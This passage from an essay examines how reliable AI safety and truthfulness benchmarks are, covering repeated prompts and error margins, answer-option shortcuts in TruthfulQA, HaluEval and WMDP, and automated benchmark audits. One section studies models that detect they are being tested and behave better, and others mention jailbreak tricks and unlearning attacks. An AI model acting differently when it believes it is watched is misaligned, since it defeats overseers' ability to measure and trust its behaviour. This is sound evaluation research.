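The usual way to correct a margin of error for repeated items comes from survey research, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety prompts:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of unrelated items that would give an equally precise score. The dataset has n items in groups of m wordings. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. It ranges from 0, when a model's results within a group are no more alike than its results across groups, to 1, when the model either succeeds on every wording in a group or fails on every one.

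If a dataset has 500 prompts in groups of 10, and the correlation between results within a group (ρ) is 0.8, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 61. For a model that fails half the time, the 95% margin of error is then about 12.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for 500 independent prompts.

| Correlation within groups (ρ) | Effective sample size | Margin of error at a 50% rate |
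|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 0.1 | 263 | ±6.0 points |
| 0.28 | 142 | ±8.2 points |
| 0.8 | 61 | ±12.5 points |
| 1 | 50 | ±13.9 points |

Adding more wordings of the same requests barely increases the dataset's effective size. With 1,000 wordings of each of the 50 requests, the dataset would have 50,000 prompts but an effective size of about 62.

The value of ρ has to be measured, and 0.8 is only an illustration. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of grouping on three tests of general ability with Anthropic's models. One of them, MGSM, has 250 mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages. Its true standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The true standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test. Results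 on near-identical harmful prompts are probably more correlated than results on translations of a mathematics question, because a model that refuses one request for help with a bomb will usually refuse the next. Even a low correlation matters when the groups are large. BBQ has about 180 items for each of its 325 templates, and at a ρ of 0.1 its 58,492 items would be worth about 3,100 independent items. That is plenty for an overall score but could be too few for a score on one social group.

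Miller's own method avoids having to choose a value for ρ. It adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

SE²(grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group, and s̄ is the average score. When both items score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and the error grows. If scores within the groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. The tester needs to know which items belong to the same group, but many datasets don't record that.

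Uneven groups make the problem worse than the simple formula suggests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) says that the average group size is a reasonable substitute when groups differ in size, but it isn't for the 200 questions in FUSE. Their average group has 1.23 questions, and Jin and colleagues conclude that intervals based on 200 questions are too narrow by a factor of 1.11. That is correct for a score that counts each group once, but in a plain average over all 200 questions, the group of 12 has 12 times the weight of a single question. If a model always gets the questions in a group all right or all wrong, the group sizes imply a factor of about 1.56, equivalent to having 82 independent questions.

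Repetition also weakens the evidence from a perfect score. If a model fails on none of 500 independent prompts, its true failure rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If repetition reduces the effective size (n_eff) to 61, that limit rises to roughly 5%. Kaur warns that using n_eff this way gives only an approximation and recommends modelling the groups statistically.

Sampling several responses to each prompt also creates groups of related items. For its Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and found problematic responses to four of the prompts. Kaur points out that the 1,640 responses still test only 328 prompts. The card's results can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can produce a problematic response (between 0.3% and 3.1%), but not the share of responses that are problematic, which is closer to what users experience.

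Many safety tests were small to begin with. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 prompts and that researchers often use only 40 to 159 of them to save computing time. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 unrelated prompts, its true success rate could be anywhere from 42% to 58%. This range assumes that the prompts are a random sample of all the prompts the tester cares about, but datasets such as AdvBench were not randomly sampled. Beyer and colleagues therefore expect the real uncertainty to be much larger.

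Adaptive testing, a method from educational testing, also suggests that many items add little. Software chooses each new item based on the model's earlier responses. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) tried this on six safety benchmarks and needed only about a hundredth of the items on some of them. The reduction was largest where items differed widely in how well they separate safe models from unsafe ones. These results don't measure repetition, because an item can be uninformative without being a duplicate, for instance if every model refuses it.

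### Test prompts and real requests

A dataset with no repetition could still consist of prompts that nobody would send. People wrote the items by hand in 70 of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, but the writers were mostly the researchers who built the datasets. Very few of the datasets contain natural conversations with chatbots. Machine-written prompts may not be much less realistic than handwritten ones, since one set of 200 harmful questions from GPT-3.5 resembles SimpleSafetyTests, which people wrote.

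Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to each other was about three times their average similarity to the real queries (0.19 against 0.055, measured with embeddings). A method based on word counts gave nearly the same result.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because prompts about crime would resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary requests for recipes or code, even if real criminals had written them. On two other measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur accepts that the comparison covers only ordinary use and that the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks. Testing that would take a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur believes doesn't exist.

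*You Shouldn't Have Asked* found 19,829 single English prompts in the same LMSYS collection that two separate content filters had marked as unsafe, and these could serve as a partial substitute. Comparing AdvBench with them would come closer to answering the question. But if the mix is similar to WildChat's, most of them are sexual requests rather than skilled attacks, so the comparison wouldn't answer it completely.

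Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest as highly repetitive in structure. Every AdvBench prompt is a command, but real users also ask questions, and earlier studies cited in SORRY-Bench found that models refuse commands and questions at different rates. An AdvBench score therefore covers only one style of request. Beyer and colleagues suspect that such narrow data helps explain why crude tricks, such as putting a request into the past tense, have worked on models that seemed safe. They suggest searching collections such as WildChat for real harmful requests and for harmless ones that a model wrongly refused.

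Real messages used as test items can be vague or contain private information, and somebody still has to decide the right response.

### Whether models recognise test items

Artificial prompts would distort test scores more if models could detect that they were being tested and behaved better as a result. The scores would then measure behaviour that users don't see.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. The researchers ask each model about many transcripts, using several versions of the question, and combine the answers into a probability. The collection has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and the researchers generate new test transcripts for each model they evaluate.

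A high score on such a task should be interpreted with care, because the test and real transcripts also differ in their mix of chats and coding sessions. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, where long coding sessions are more common. A model could be right 62% of the time by labelling every chat a test and every coding session real.

Prompt format has misled researchers who look for signs that a model recognizes a test by using probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes work by Devbunova, who found that probes trained on benchmark prompts and ordinary chats mostly detected the prompt's format. Devbunova then trained probes on paired data in which format no longer revealed a prompt's origin, and a real signal about testing remained.

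Whether a model can detect a test matters less if the only question is whether its safety score is accurate. A model that refuses more often when a prompt looks like AdvBench will get an inflated score either way. One way to check for this would be to write the same harmful requests in both a template's wording and a real user's wording, and compare the refusal rates.

### Comparing one changed word

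Unlike real messages, templates let a researcher change one word and keep everything else the same. In real conversations, people who mention that they are deaf may also ask about different things from people who don't, so a difference in the chatbot's replies could have many causes.

Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference in a model's output caused by the identity mentioned in the prompt. They used HolisticBias to test for it in older models, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2.0. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear that when a user claimed to be "an autistic dad", but told a user who claimed to be a left-handed grandma that it was one too. Because HolisticBias places hundreds of descriptors in the same sentences, the researchers could show that such sympathy varied with the descriptor.

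*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studies refusals using templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" The model has reason to decline one version because it lacks the knowledge, and the other for safety, such as when the target is real and sensitive. Because both versions ask for a phone number, a difference in the model's internal activity is more likely to come from the reason for refusing than from the subject of the request.

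The similarity that makes templated items poor evidence for an average score is an advantage in such comparisons. If the scores of two versions of a sentence each have variance v and correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2v(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.8, that is a fifth of what two unrelated sentences would give, so researchers need only a fifth as many pairs to detect the same difference. (Miller recommends the same calculation for comparing two models on the same questions.)

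Swapping a single word in a template can still change more than the researcher intended. Rare words and long phrases are less probable in any sentence, regardless of what a model has learned about the people they describe. Smith and colleagues allowed for this by including invented words as a baseline, and in one comparison they used only descriptors that the model splits into the same number of tokens. Templates can also leave cues that give away the right answer. A difference that appears in all 26 HolisticBias templates may not appear when a user mentions being deaf halfway through a long conversation about something else.

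## Questions that can be answered from surface cues

Handwritten items can contain shortcuts too. The usual way to find them is a question-blind test, which gives a person or program only the answer options. TruthfulQA has failed this test three times, twice after its makers revised it to fix the problem.

### The TruthfulQA dispute

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA mainly for open-ended questions. They wrote several true and false reference answers to each question, many of them paraphrases of each other, so that a judge would recognise a response however the model worded it. They then reused these answers as multiple-choice options. In one popular version, a single true answer appears with several false ones. Testers originally measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Later, testers commonly showed the model all the options at once, which lets it compare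 them.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post about work by the researchers Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, warned people not to use the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% of it right by comparing the options, with the question hidden. The tree relies on two exam tricks. One is to rule out any option that implies another. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", and only one option can be correct, so the first must be wrong. The other is to pick the odd one out. When most of the options describe falling into a lake, drowning or dying, and one says that nothing happens, that one is correct. The tree applies both tricks and guesses from whichever set of remaining options is smaller.

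Turner and Kurzeja calculated the 79.6% from 256 questions that they had labelled by hand, on which random guessing would get 22.4%. When a language model had to apply the tricks, the tree got 66.6%. The 79.6% is probably slightly too high, since a colleague later found a logical slip in the labelling. Even so, Turner and Kurzeja gave the state of the art in November 2024, for models that could see the question, as only 80.8%. (They also list a score of 95.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had 256 solved examples in its prompt.)

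TruthfulQA's makers replied the same month with a version that pairs a true answer with one false answer, so a model can't find the true answer by looking for the odd one out. They picked the false answers by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length.

They also argued that older results were probably sound, because capable models should have done better on the old version if they had been using the extra options as hints, but nearly all did better on the new one. This argument is weak. Guessing gets 50% with two options and only about 22% with several, so a model could lose some useful hints and still score higher. The close match between models' scores on the two versions is better evidence, though it would also appear if every model used the hints to about the same extent.

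In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger guesser for the new version of TruthfulQA. They taught Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. TruthfulQA has no training set, so they trained the model on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, where it was right 83% of the time.

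Shortcuts may explain only part of that score. TruthfulQA's options are often complete statements, so a reader can tell which is true without seeing the question. For example, one option says that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system, and another says that they grow into watermelons in your stomach. Qwen3-4B had learned many facts before the extra training, and the test is supposed to measure that knowledge. The model may also have been trained on TruthfulQA itself. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found 47% of the dataset's items on web pages, and its search tool missed some items that people could find by hand. Separating shortcuts from knowledge requires a guesser with no prior knowledge.

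### Six features of wording

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a guesser of this kind. Their classifier receives only six numbers about each answer, not its text: the number of negation words, whether it opens with a negation, how much it hedges (with words such as "probably"), its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are.

Namjoo and colleagues used the 790 pairs in the two-option version, or 1,580 answers. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation and kept the two answers to each question in the same fold. The two answers often share wording and length, so splitting them between the training and test data could have distorted the result.

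The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497. Most of the signal comes from negation, and the count of negation words is the strongest single cue.

| Features used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Without the negation count | 62.5% | 0.641 |
| Without either negation feature | 58.2% | 0.592 |
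| Without hedging | 68.0% | 0.707 |
| Without word count | 68.4% | 0.709 |

The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, so choosing an answer that contains it is always correct. The attempt to match answer lengths worked fairly well, since true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6.

Namjoo and colleagues note that their classifier beats the top score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard (66.9% in May 2026), but they warn that the two scores measure different things. The top-scoring model also had only 8 billion parameters, and strong models come close to human performance on the two-option version of TruthfulQA.

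It is debatable whether the negation cue is a fault. The questions are about popular misconceptions, and the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. If somebody asks what happens to people who smash a mirror, "nothing in particular" is a good answer, and rewording it to avoid the negation would only make the test stranger. Namjoo and colleagues accept this point.

Because of the cue, a high score could come from learned facts or from a learned habit of contradicting each question's apparent premise. A model with only that habit would do badly on questions where the surprising answer is yes, such as whether a banana is a berry. A test with many such questions could distinguish between the two explanations.

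### How Audit-Prune removes the cue

Namjoo and colleagues chose to delete pairs instead of rewording them, because new wording would need new fact-checking. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, takes a target AUC and looks for a large set of pairs that meets it. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so it works greedily:

1. Fit the classifier to the current pairs. Record the weight of each feature and whether true or false answers have more of it on average.
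2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the pattern.
3. Delete the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier and measure the AUC again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the AUC is at or below the target.
5. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that leave the AUC at or below the target. Keep going until no more can return.

The score in step 2 is

b = Σ |β| × |Δz|

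where β is a feature's weight and Δz is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum covers only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole.

A made-up example with two features shows how this works. Suppose that true answers tend to have more negations and more words. The standard deviations are 0.5 negations and 4 words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for words. Four of the pairs look like this:

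| Pair | Extra negations in the true answer | Extra words in the true answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 |
| B | 1 | −4 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm deletes pair A first. The true answer in pair B is shorter than the false one, which goes against the trend, so length adds nothing to B's score. Pair D scores zero because its negation is in the false answer, and keeping it weakens the cue. Suppose deleting A and then B lowers the AUC to 0.525, below the target of 0.53. The algorithm then tests restoring A. With B gone, this raises the AUC only to 0.529, so A returns to the dataset. Restoring B as well would push the AUC over the target, so B stays out.

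With a target AUC of 0.53, Audit-Prune deleted 403 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs and restored 89, which left 476. On these pairs the classifier has an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%, and models rank in much the same order as on the full set. AFLite, an older filter that deletes examples a group of classifiers can predict from embeddings, left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it chooses its deletions to lower this AUC.

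For the same reason, the 0.528 is only weak evidence that the cleaned set has no other shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues say that a low AUC on their six features doesn't certify a dataset as free of leaks. Chandak and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers cleaned HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to make it harder for models to answer from the options alone. A guesser trained on the options still got 93% of the cleaned version right, compared with 87% of the original.

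Deleting pairs also changes what the test covers. All 37 categories remain, but only 6 of the 22 pairs on superstitions do, and 3 of the 16 on nutrition, compared with 14 of the 16 on misquotations. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad rather than concentrated on any topic, which seems to understate how uneven it was. Superstitions are central to what TruthfulQA was made to test, and "nothing happens" is true more often for them than for other topics. Six pairs are too few to show whether a chatbot repeats superstitions.

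### Hallucination datasets that leak more

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks. The two that leaked more than TruthfulQA both test whether a model can recognise hallucinations (invented facts). The table shows these two and some of the others.

| Benchmark | Subject | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Invented facts in short answers | 94.4% | 0.973 |
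| MedHallu | Invented medical findings | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Popular misconceptions | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Invented facts in model-written text | 72.7% | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Claims to check against evidence | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 75.0% | 0.542 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 50.2% | 0.509 |

Accuracy can be misleading on OpenBookQA because each question has four options, so a classifier that labels every option incorrect is right 75% of the time. The trained classifier's AUC of 0.542 shows that it learned very little.

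In HaluEval QA, the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones average 2.3. If a question asked for the capital of Australia, the correct answer might be "Canberra" and the false one "The capital of Australia is the large coastal city of Sydney". Anyone could spot most of the false answers by counting words. Without length features, the classifier's AUC drops to 0.544, where 0.5 is chance level.

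MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical paper with a false conclusion written by a language model. Word count alone distinguishes the true conclusions from the false ones with an AUC of 0.710, and adding other surface features raises the AUC to 0.821.

Later datasets can inherit these faults. In HaluBench, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, 10,000 of the 14,900 test items are copied word for word from HaluEval QA, along with their labels. A classifier that saw neither the question nor the source text predicted the labels of the copied items with an AUC of 0.971. If it was right on about 94% of those items, as on HaluEval QA, and guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 80% on HaluBench overall. A company that tested its detector only on HaluBench could therefore report 80% accuracy even if the detector mostly measured the length of the answer.

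### Whether models use the cues

Models don't always exploit an easy cue. Turner and Kurzeja found that they could classify HaluEval QA answers with 93.3% accuracy by calling any answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination. GPT-3.5 was only 62.6% accurate, even though it saw the question and the relevant background, so it clearly wasn't making much use of length.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the answer options alone even when they can see the question. They assembled 820 questions designed to expose this reliance, drawn from six commonsense datasets that models can often answer without the question. None of the 12 models they tested showed it. Those models are now old, and the questions weren't about safety.

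A model that sees only the answer options may still find the correct one by reasoning rather than by a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options from three general benchmarks without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a science test for schoolchildren. The researchers then read 180 written chains of reasoning from three of the models. Some were shallow, such as one that chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that made no sense or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC items where a model tried to guess the question, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly.

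A written chain of reasoning may not reflect how a model really reached its answer. These chains passed three consistency checks, so they are reasonable but not conclusive evidence. They can also help a dataset's author fix an item. One ARC question has four options for what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this shortcut stopped working.

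In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues turned this distinction into a stricter test. Three strong models answer from the options alone and also guess the question. The test counts an item as having a shortcut only if the models' majority answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. This rule would have been useful for interpreting the 83% result on TruthfulQA, although a model that recognises a true statement may not need to guess the question.

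Training a classifier on a dataset is riskier than testing on it, because the classifier can learn any cue that predicts the label. To see how much a classifier learns from TruthfulQA's wording, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs that reverse the dataset's usual pattern, so that the true answers are short, positive statements and the false ones open with a negation, such as "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". They then trained nine classifiers on language model embeddings of either the full TruthfulQA or the 476 cleaned pairs.

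Five of the nine models did significantly better on the reversed pairs after training on the cleaned set than after training on the full set. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Guessing would get 50%, so after training on the full set it favored false statements that sounded like denials, and cleaning reduced this bias without removing it. Training on a random set of 476 pairs gave 24.2%, so the size of the cleaned set doesn't explain the improvement. On another 131 pairs with natural wording, the choice of training set made no clear difference to any of the nine.

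The reversed pairs are rather awkwardly worded. A language model wrote them under strict rules, and an automatic check flagged 40 of the last 111 because the rewording had changed the false claim. People later verified that the changed claims were still false. The experiment also provides little evidence about chatbots that answer TruthfulQA questions without having trained on them. But people also use the dataset for training, for example to find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to truthfulness, and a direction found this way might partly represent negation.

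*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) studied datasets that combine images and text, including MSSBench, which pairs each request with a safe photograph and a dangerous one. For example, someone asking how to photograph moving trains is either above a rail yard or on the track. The safe images came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from a web search, so their sizes differed. A rule that calls every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe is right on 82.3% of the chat items, and only one of seven commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, did better. The study also found evidence that models did not rely on image size.

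When the researchers padded every image to the same size, the two open models that were best at ranking dangerous scenes above safe ones did almost as well as before, so they evidently hadn't been using image size. Image size still makes the benchmark hard to interpret, because nobody can tell from the score alone whether another model uses it.

### Shortcuts in tests of dangerous knowledge

WMDP is a set of four-option questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed this knowledge from a model, either by unlearning (extra training meant to erase it) or by keeping it out of the training text, so a low score is better. Shortcuts make these methods look less effective than they are, because a model without the knowledge can still use them to guess correctly.

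*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) warns that a low score could create a false sense of safety. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model would help somebody plan or carry out an attack, and they may miss dangers that appear only in longer tasks.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) contains the most detailed shortcut test on the biology questions. Three language models were given only the answer options and got 50% to 55% right, about twice the rate of guessing. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The researchers called these 405 shortcut questions and the other 868 robust, then compared a model trained on ordinary text with models whose training text had been filtered to remove dangerous biology.

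| Training text | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

*Deep Ignorance* treats the gap between the last two columns as confirmation that the benchmark contains many exploitable patterns. Judging by the same numbers, knowledge of biology also seems to matter a lot on the shortcut questions. The strong filter removed knowledge and presumably left test-taking skills intact, yet the model's score fell by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by less than 9 on the robust ones. If surface cues were enough to answer the 405 shortcut questions, the model's score on them should hardly have changed.

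Many of the 405 questions are probably easy because a model that knows some biology can recognise the one true statement among the options. The filtered model still got 49% of them right, so some may also be answerable through shortcuts. Removing all 405 makes the test harder to guess but also discards questions that measure knowledge.

Some cues are easy to identify. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. Options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, tended to choose "All of the above" whatever the other options were, even when it came first in the list.

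The researchers also tried all 24 possible orders of the four options. Gemma-2b-it got 172 questions right in every order. When they removed the question, the model still got 39 of those 172 (23%) right in every order. The model may actually know the answers to the other 133, and that knowledge is the more suitable target for unlearning experiments.

Answer length may also affect tests of whether unlearning lasts. An attacker can sometimes bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost, and researchers measure this by the rise in the model's score. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where an attack raised accuracy (52%), and in one of the other seven (14%). The sample is far too small to settle anything, but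 some attacks may restore a habit of picking long answers, which would have the same effect on the score as recovered hacking knowledge.

### Hiding the options

One way to avoid these cues is to hide the list of options from the model. *Deep Ignorance* gave the model each possible answer separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length. On this version, the model with the strong filter scored 24.4%, about what guessing would get, and the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. The filtered model scored about 35% on the robust multiple-choice questions, however. Those questions may contain cues that the three guessers missed, or the model may know enough to compare answers but not enough to favor the right one when each is shown separately. The two sets of questions also differ, because 197 WMDP biology questions make no sense without their options.

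Chandak and colleagues have the model write its own answer instead of choosing from options. In this method, which they call answer matching, a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. They compared answer matching with multiple choice on mathematics problems, where a program can verify the answers, and measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the matcher, while multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked correct options for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

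Answer matching works only if a question is specific enough to have one right answer. The researchers checked 800 questions that they had already filtered for suitability from a general knowledge test, and only 493 qualified. TruthfulQA would be a hard case, because there are many truthful ways to say that a broken mirror won't bring bad luck. Its original open format deals with this by listing several reference answers, including the paraphrases that later revealed the correct answers in the multiple-choice version.

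## Automated audits and the errors they make

Question-blind tests and label checks each look for one kind of fault. An AI agent that can open files could look for many kinds at once, including faults in the scoring program that can't be found by reading prompts. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, tried this on 168 benchmarks with a system called Auto Benchmark Audit. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks it checked. Safety and alignment had the highest rate of the nine fields, at 42.2%.

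The audit doesn't show that two in five safety test items are broken, partly because of what it counted as a safety test and partly because nobody has measured how often its judgments of those items are wrong.

### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

The system has two agents. The first, the evidence collector, starts with a benchmark's name and the address of its data or code. It downloads the files, works out what counts as a single task, and writes a script that puts every task into the same form: the prompt, the reference answer, the location of the scoring code, and notes on where else to look. This lets the system handle both a multiple-choice exam and a programming test.

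The second agent, the auditor, is Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It examines each task in a fresh session and sorts any faults into three categories. An instruction fault is a prompt that is ambiguous, misleading or incomplete. An environment fault is a mismatch between the prompt and the software or files provided, such as an instruction to use a program that isn't installed. An evaluation fault is scoring that accepts wrong answers, rejects right ones or uses a wrong answer key. One exam question, for instance, shows a painting and asks what kind of building it was made for. The recorded answer is "royal palace", but the auditor identified the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, which he painted for a convent in Florence. A human reviewer agreed that the key was wrong.

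Each fault also gets a severity from 0 to 2. The auditor imagines giving the prompt to five experienced developers and judges whether most of them could write a solution that would pass the scoring. If they could, the severity is 0, however hard the task is. A 1 means that competent people could work out what the task requires with some effort, though some would guess wrong. A 2, which is a major fault, means that no amount of expertise would help or that the scoring is based on something other than the task in the prompt.

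Checking a task costs about 60 cents, so the whole survey would have cost roughly $20,000. The auditor usually checked 200 or 500 tasks from each large benchmark.

The five-developer test suits programming better than safety. The rubric requires that everything needed to pass be discoverable from the prompt, the files or ordinary expertise, but a refusal test deliberately doesn't tell the model that the right response is to refuse. An auditor that applied the rubric literally could flag every such item. This auditor evidently didn't always do so, since it found major faults in only 6 of 200 tasks from SAGE-Eval, which tests whether models apply known safety facts in new situations.

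### What the safety figure includes

The safety group has 22 benchmarks and 3,900 checked tasks, and the results vary enormously.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks checked | With a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefCleanBench | Methods for cleaning preference data | 116 | 115 (99.1%) |
| BenchmarkCards | Documentation of other benchmarks | 200 | 197 (98.5%) |
| BenchRisk | Reliability of other benchmarks | 27 | 26 (96.3%) |
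| SeCodePLT | Security of code that models write | 200 | 176 (88.0%) |
| Artificial Hivemind | Similarity of different models' open-ended responses | 500 | 255 (51.0%) |
| BackdoorLLM | Hidden triggers planted in models | 500 | 222 (44.4%) |
| DeceptionBench | Deceptive behaviour | 150 | 12 (8.0%) |
| OS-Harm | Harmful actions by agents that operate a computer | 110 | 8 (7.3%) |
| SAGE-Eval | Use of safety facts in new situations | 200 | 6 (3.0%) |

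PrefCleanBench, BenchmarkCards, BenchRisk and Artificial Hivemind are not ordinary safety tests. BenchmarkCards, for instance, consists of descriptions of benchmarks, so an automated auditor that checks it for a clear question and a fair scoring rule will presumably find neither. That finding may be correct, but it has no bearing on whether safety tests work.

Wang and colleagues meant to exclude material like this. Their criteria ruled out benchmarks about evaluation methods, because auditing them would be circular, and benchmarks with inherently subjective scoring, because the auditor would have nothing to check answers against. A language model helped sort the candidates, with manual spot checks on borderline cases, but some ineligible benchmarks seem to have been included. BenchRisk is easy to misclassify, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page describes its 26 rows of results as AI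 models, although the scale on the same page shows that they are benchmarks.

The published counts for the 22 benchmarks add up to 1,621 tasks with a major fault (41.6%), slightly fewer than the 1,646 in the summary table. Without the four odd benchmarks, 1,028 of the remaining 3,057 tasks have a major fault (33.6%). Safety would then rank third, behind medicine (41.5%) and professional work (38.4%). This ranking is rough because the other fields may also contain odd entries.

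A third is still a high rate, but four benchmarks (BackdoorLLM, SeCodePLT, UMU-bench and InterMT) account for 679 of the remaining 1,028 tasks. The rate in the other 14 is about 18%, and the median across all 18 is 20%. The combined rate also depends on how many tasks the auditor sampled from each benchmark. DataSIR has more than 1.6 million tasks and SAGE-Eval has 1,105, yet each contributed 200. The collector may also have misidentified what counts as a task in some benchmarks, since it found only one in SafeVideo and four in Video-SafetyBench.

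The 168 benchmarks include none of the datasets that appear most often in research on safety data, such as TruthfulQA, BBQ and AdvBench. Wang and colleagues took their benchmarks from the capability results in five recent release reports and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. They also excluded subjective scoring, and with it many of the cases where people disagree about what is harmful.

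In the safety group, 51% of the faults concerned evaluation, whereas 65% of the major faults in mathematics concerned instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge models and complicated rubrics that safety tests often need. This explanation is plausible, but the 51% also includes faults from the four odd benchmarks.

### False alarms and missed faults

People reviewed 56 of the auditor's major findings (54 according to an appendix). They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. With a sample this small, the 73% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

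The 56 findings came from 12 benchmarks that leading developers commonly report, on subjects such as programming, mathematics and office work. None is a safety benchmark. If 73% of the safety findings were also correct, and each flagged task had one finding, the share of safety tasks with a real fault would be about 25% rather than 33.6%. But flagged safety tasks had an average of 1.8 major findings each, so more than 73% of them might have at least one real fault. Any faults the audit missed would raise the true rate further.

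Reviewers also rejected some findings that sound convincing. In one task, an agent has to list official sources for 20 AI models. The auditor noticed that, for one model, the scoring accepted only a link to a personal copy of its code, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The human reviewer disagreed.

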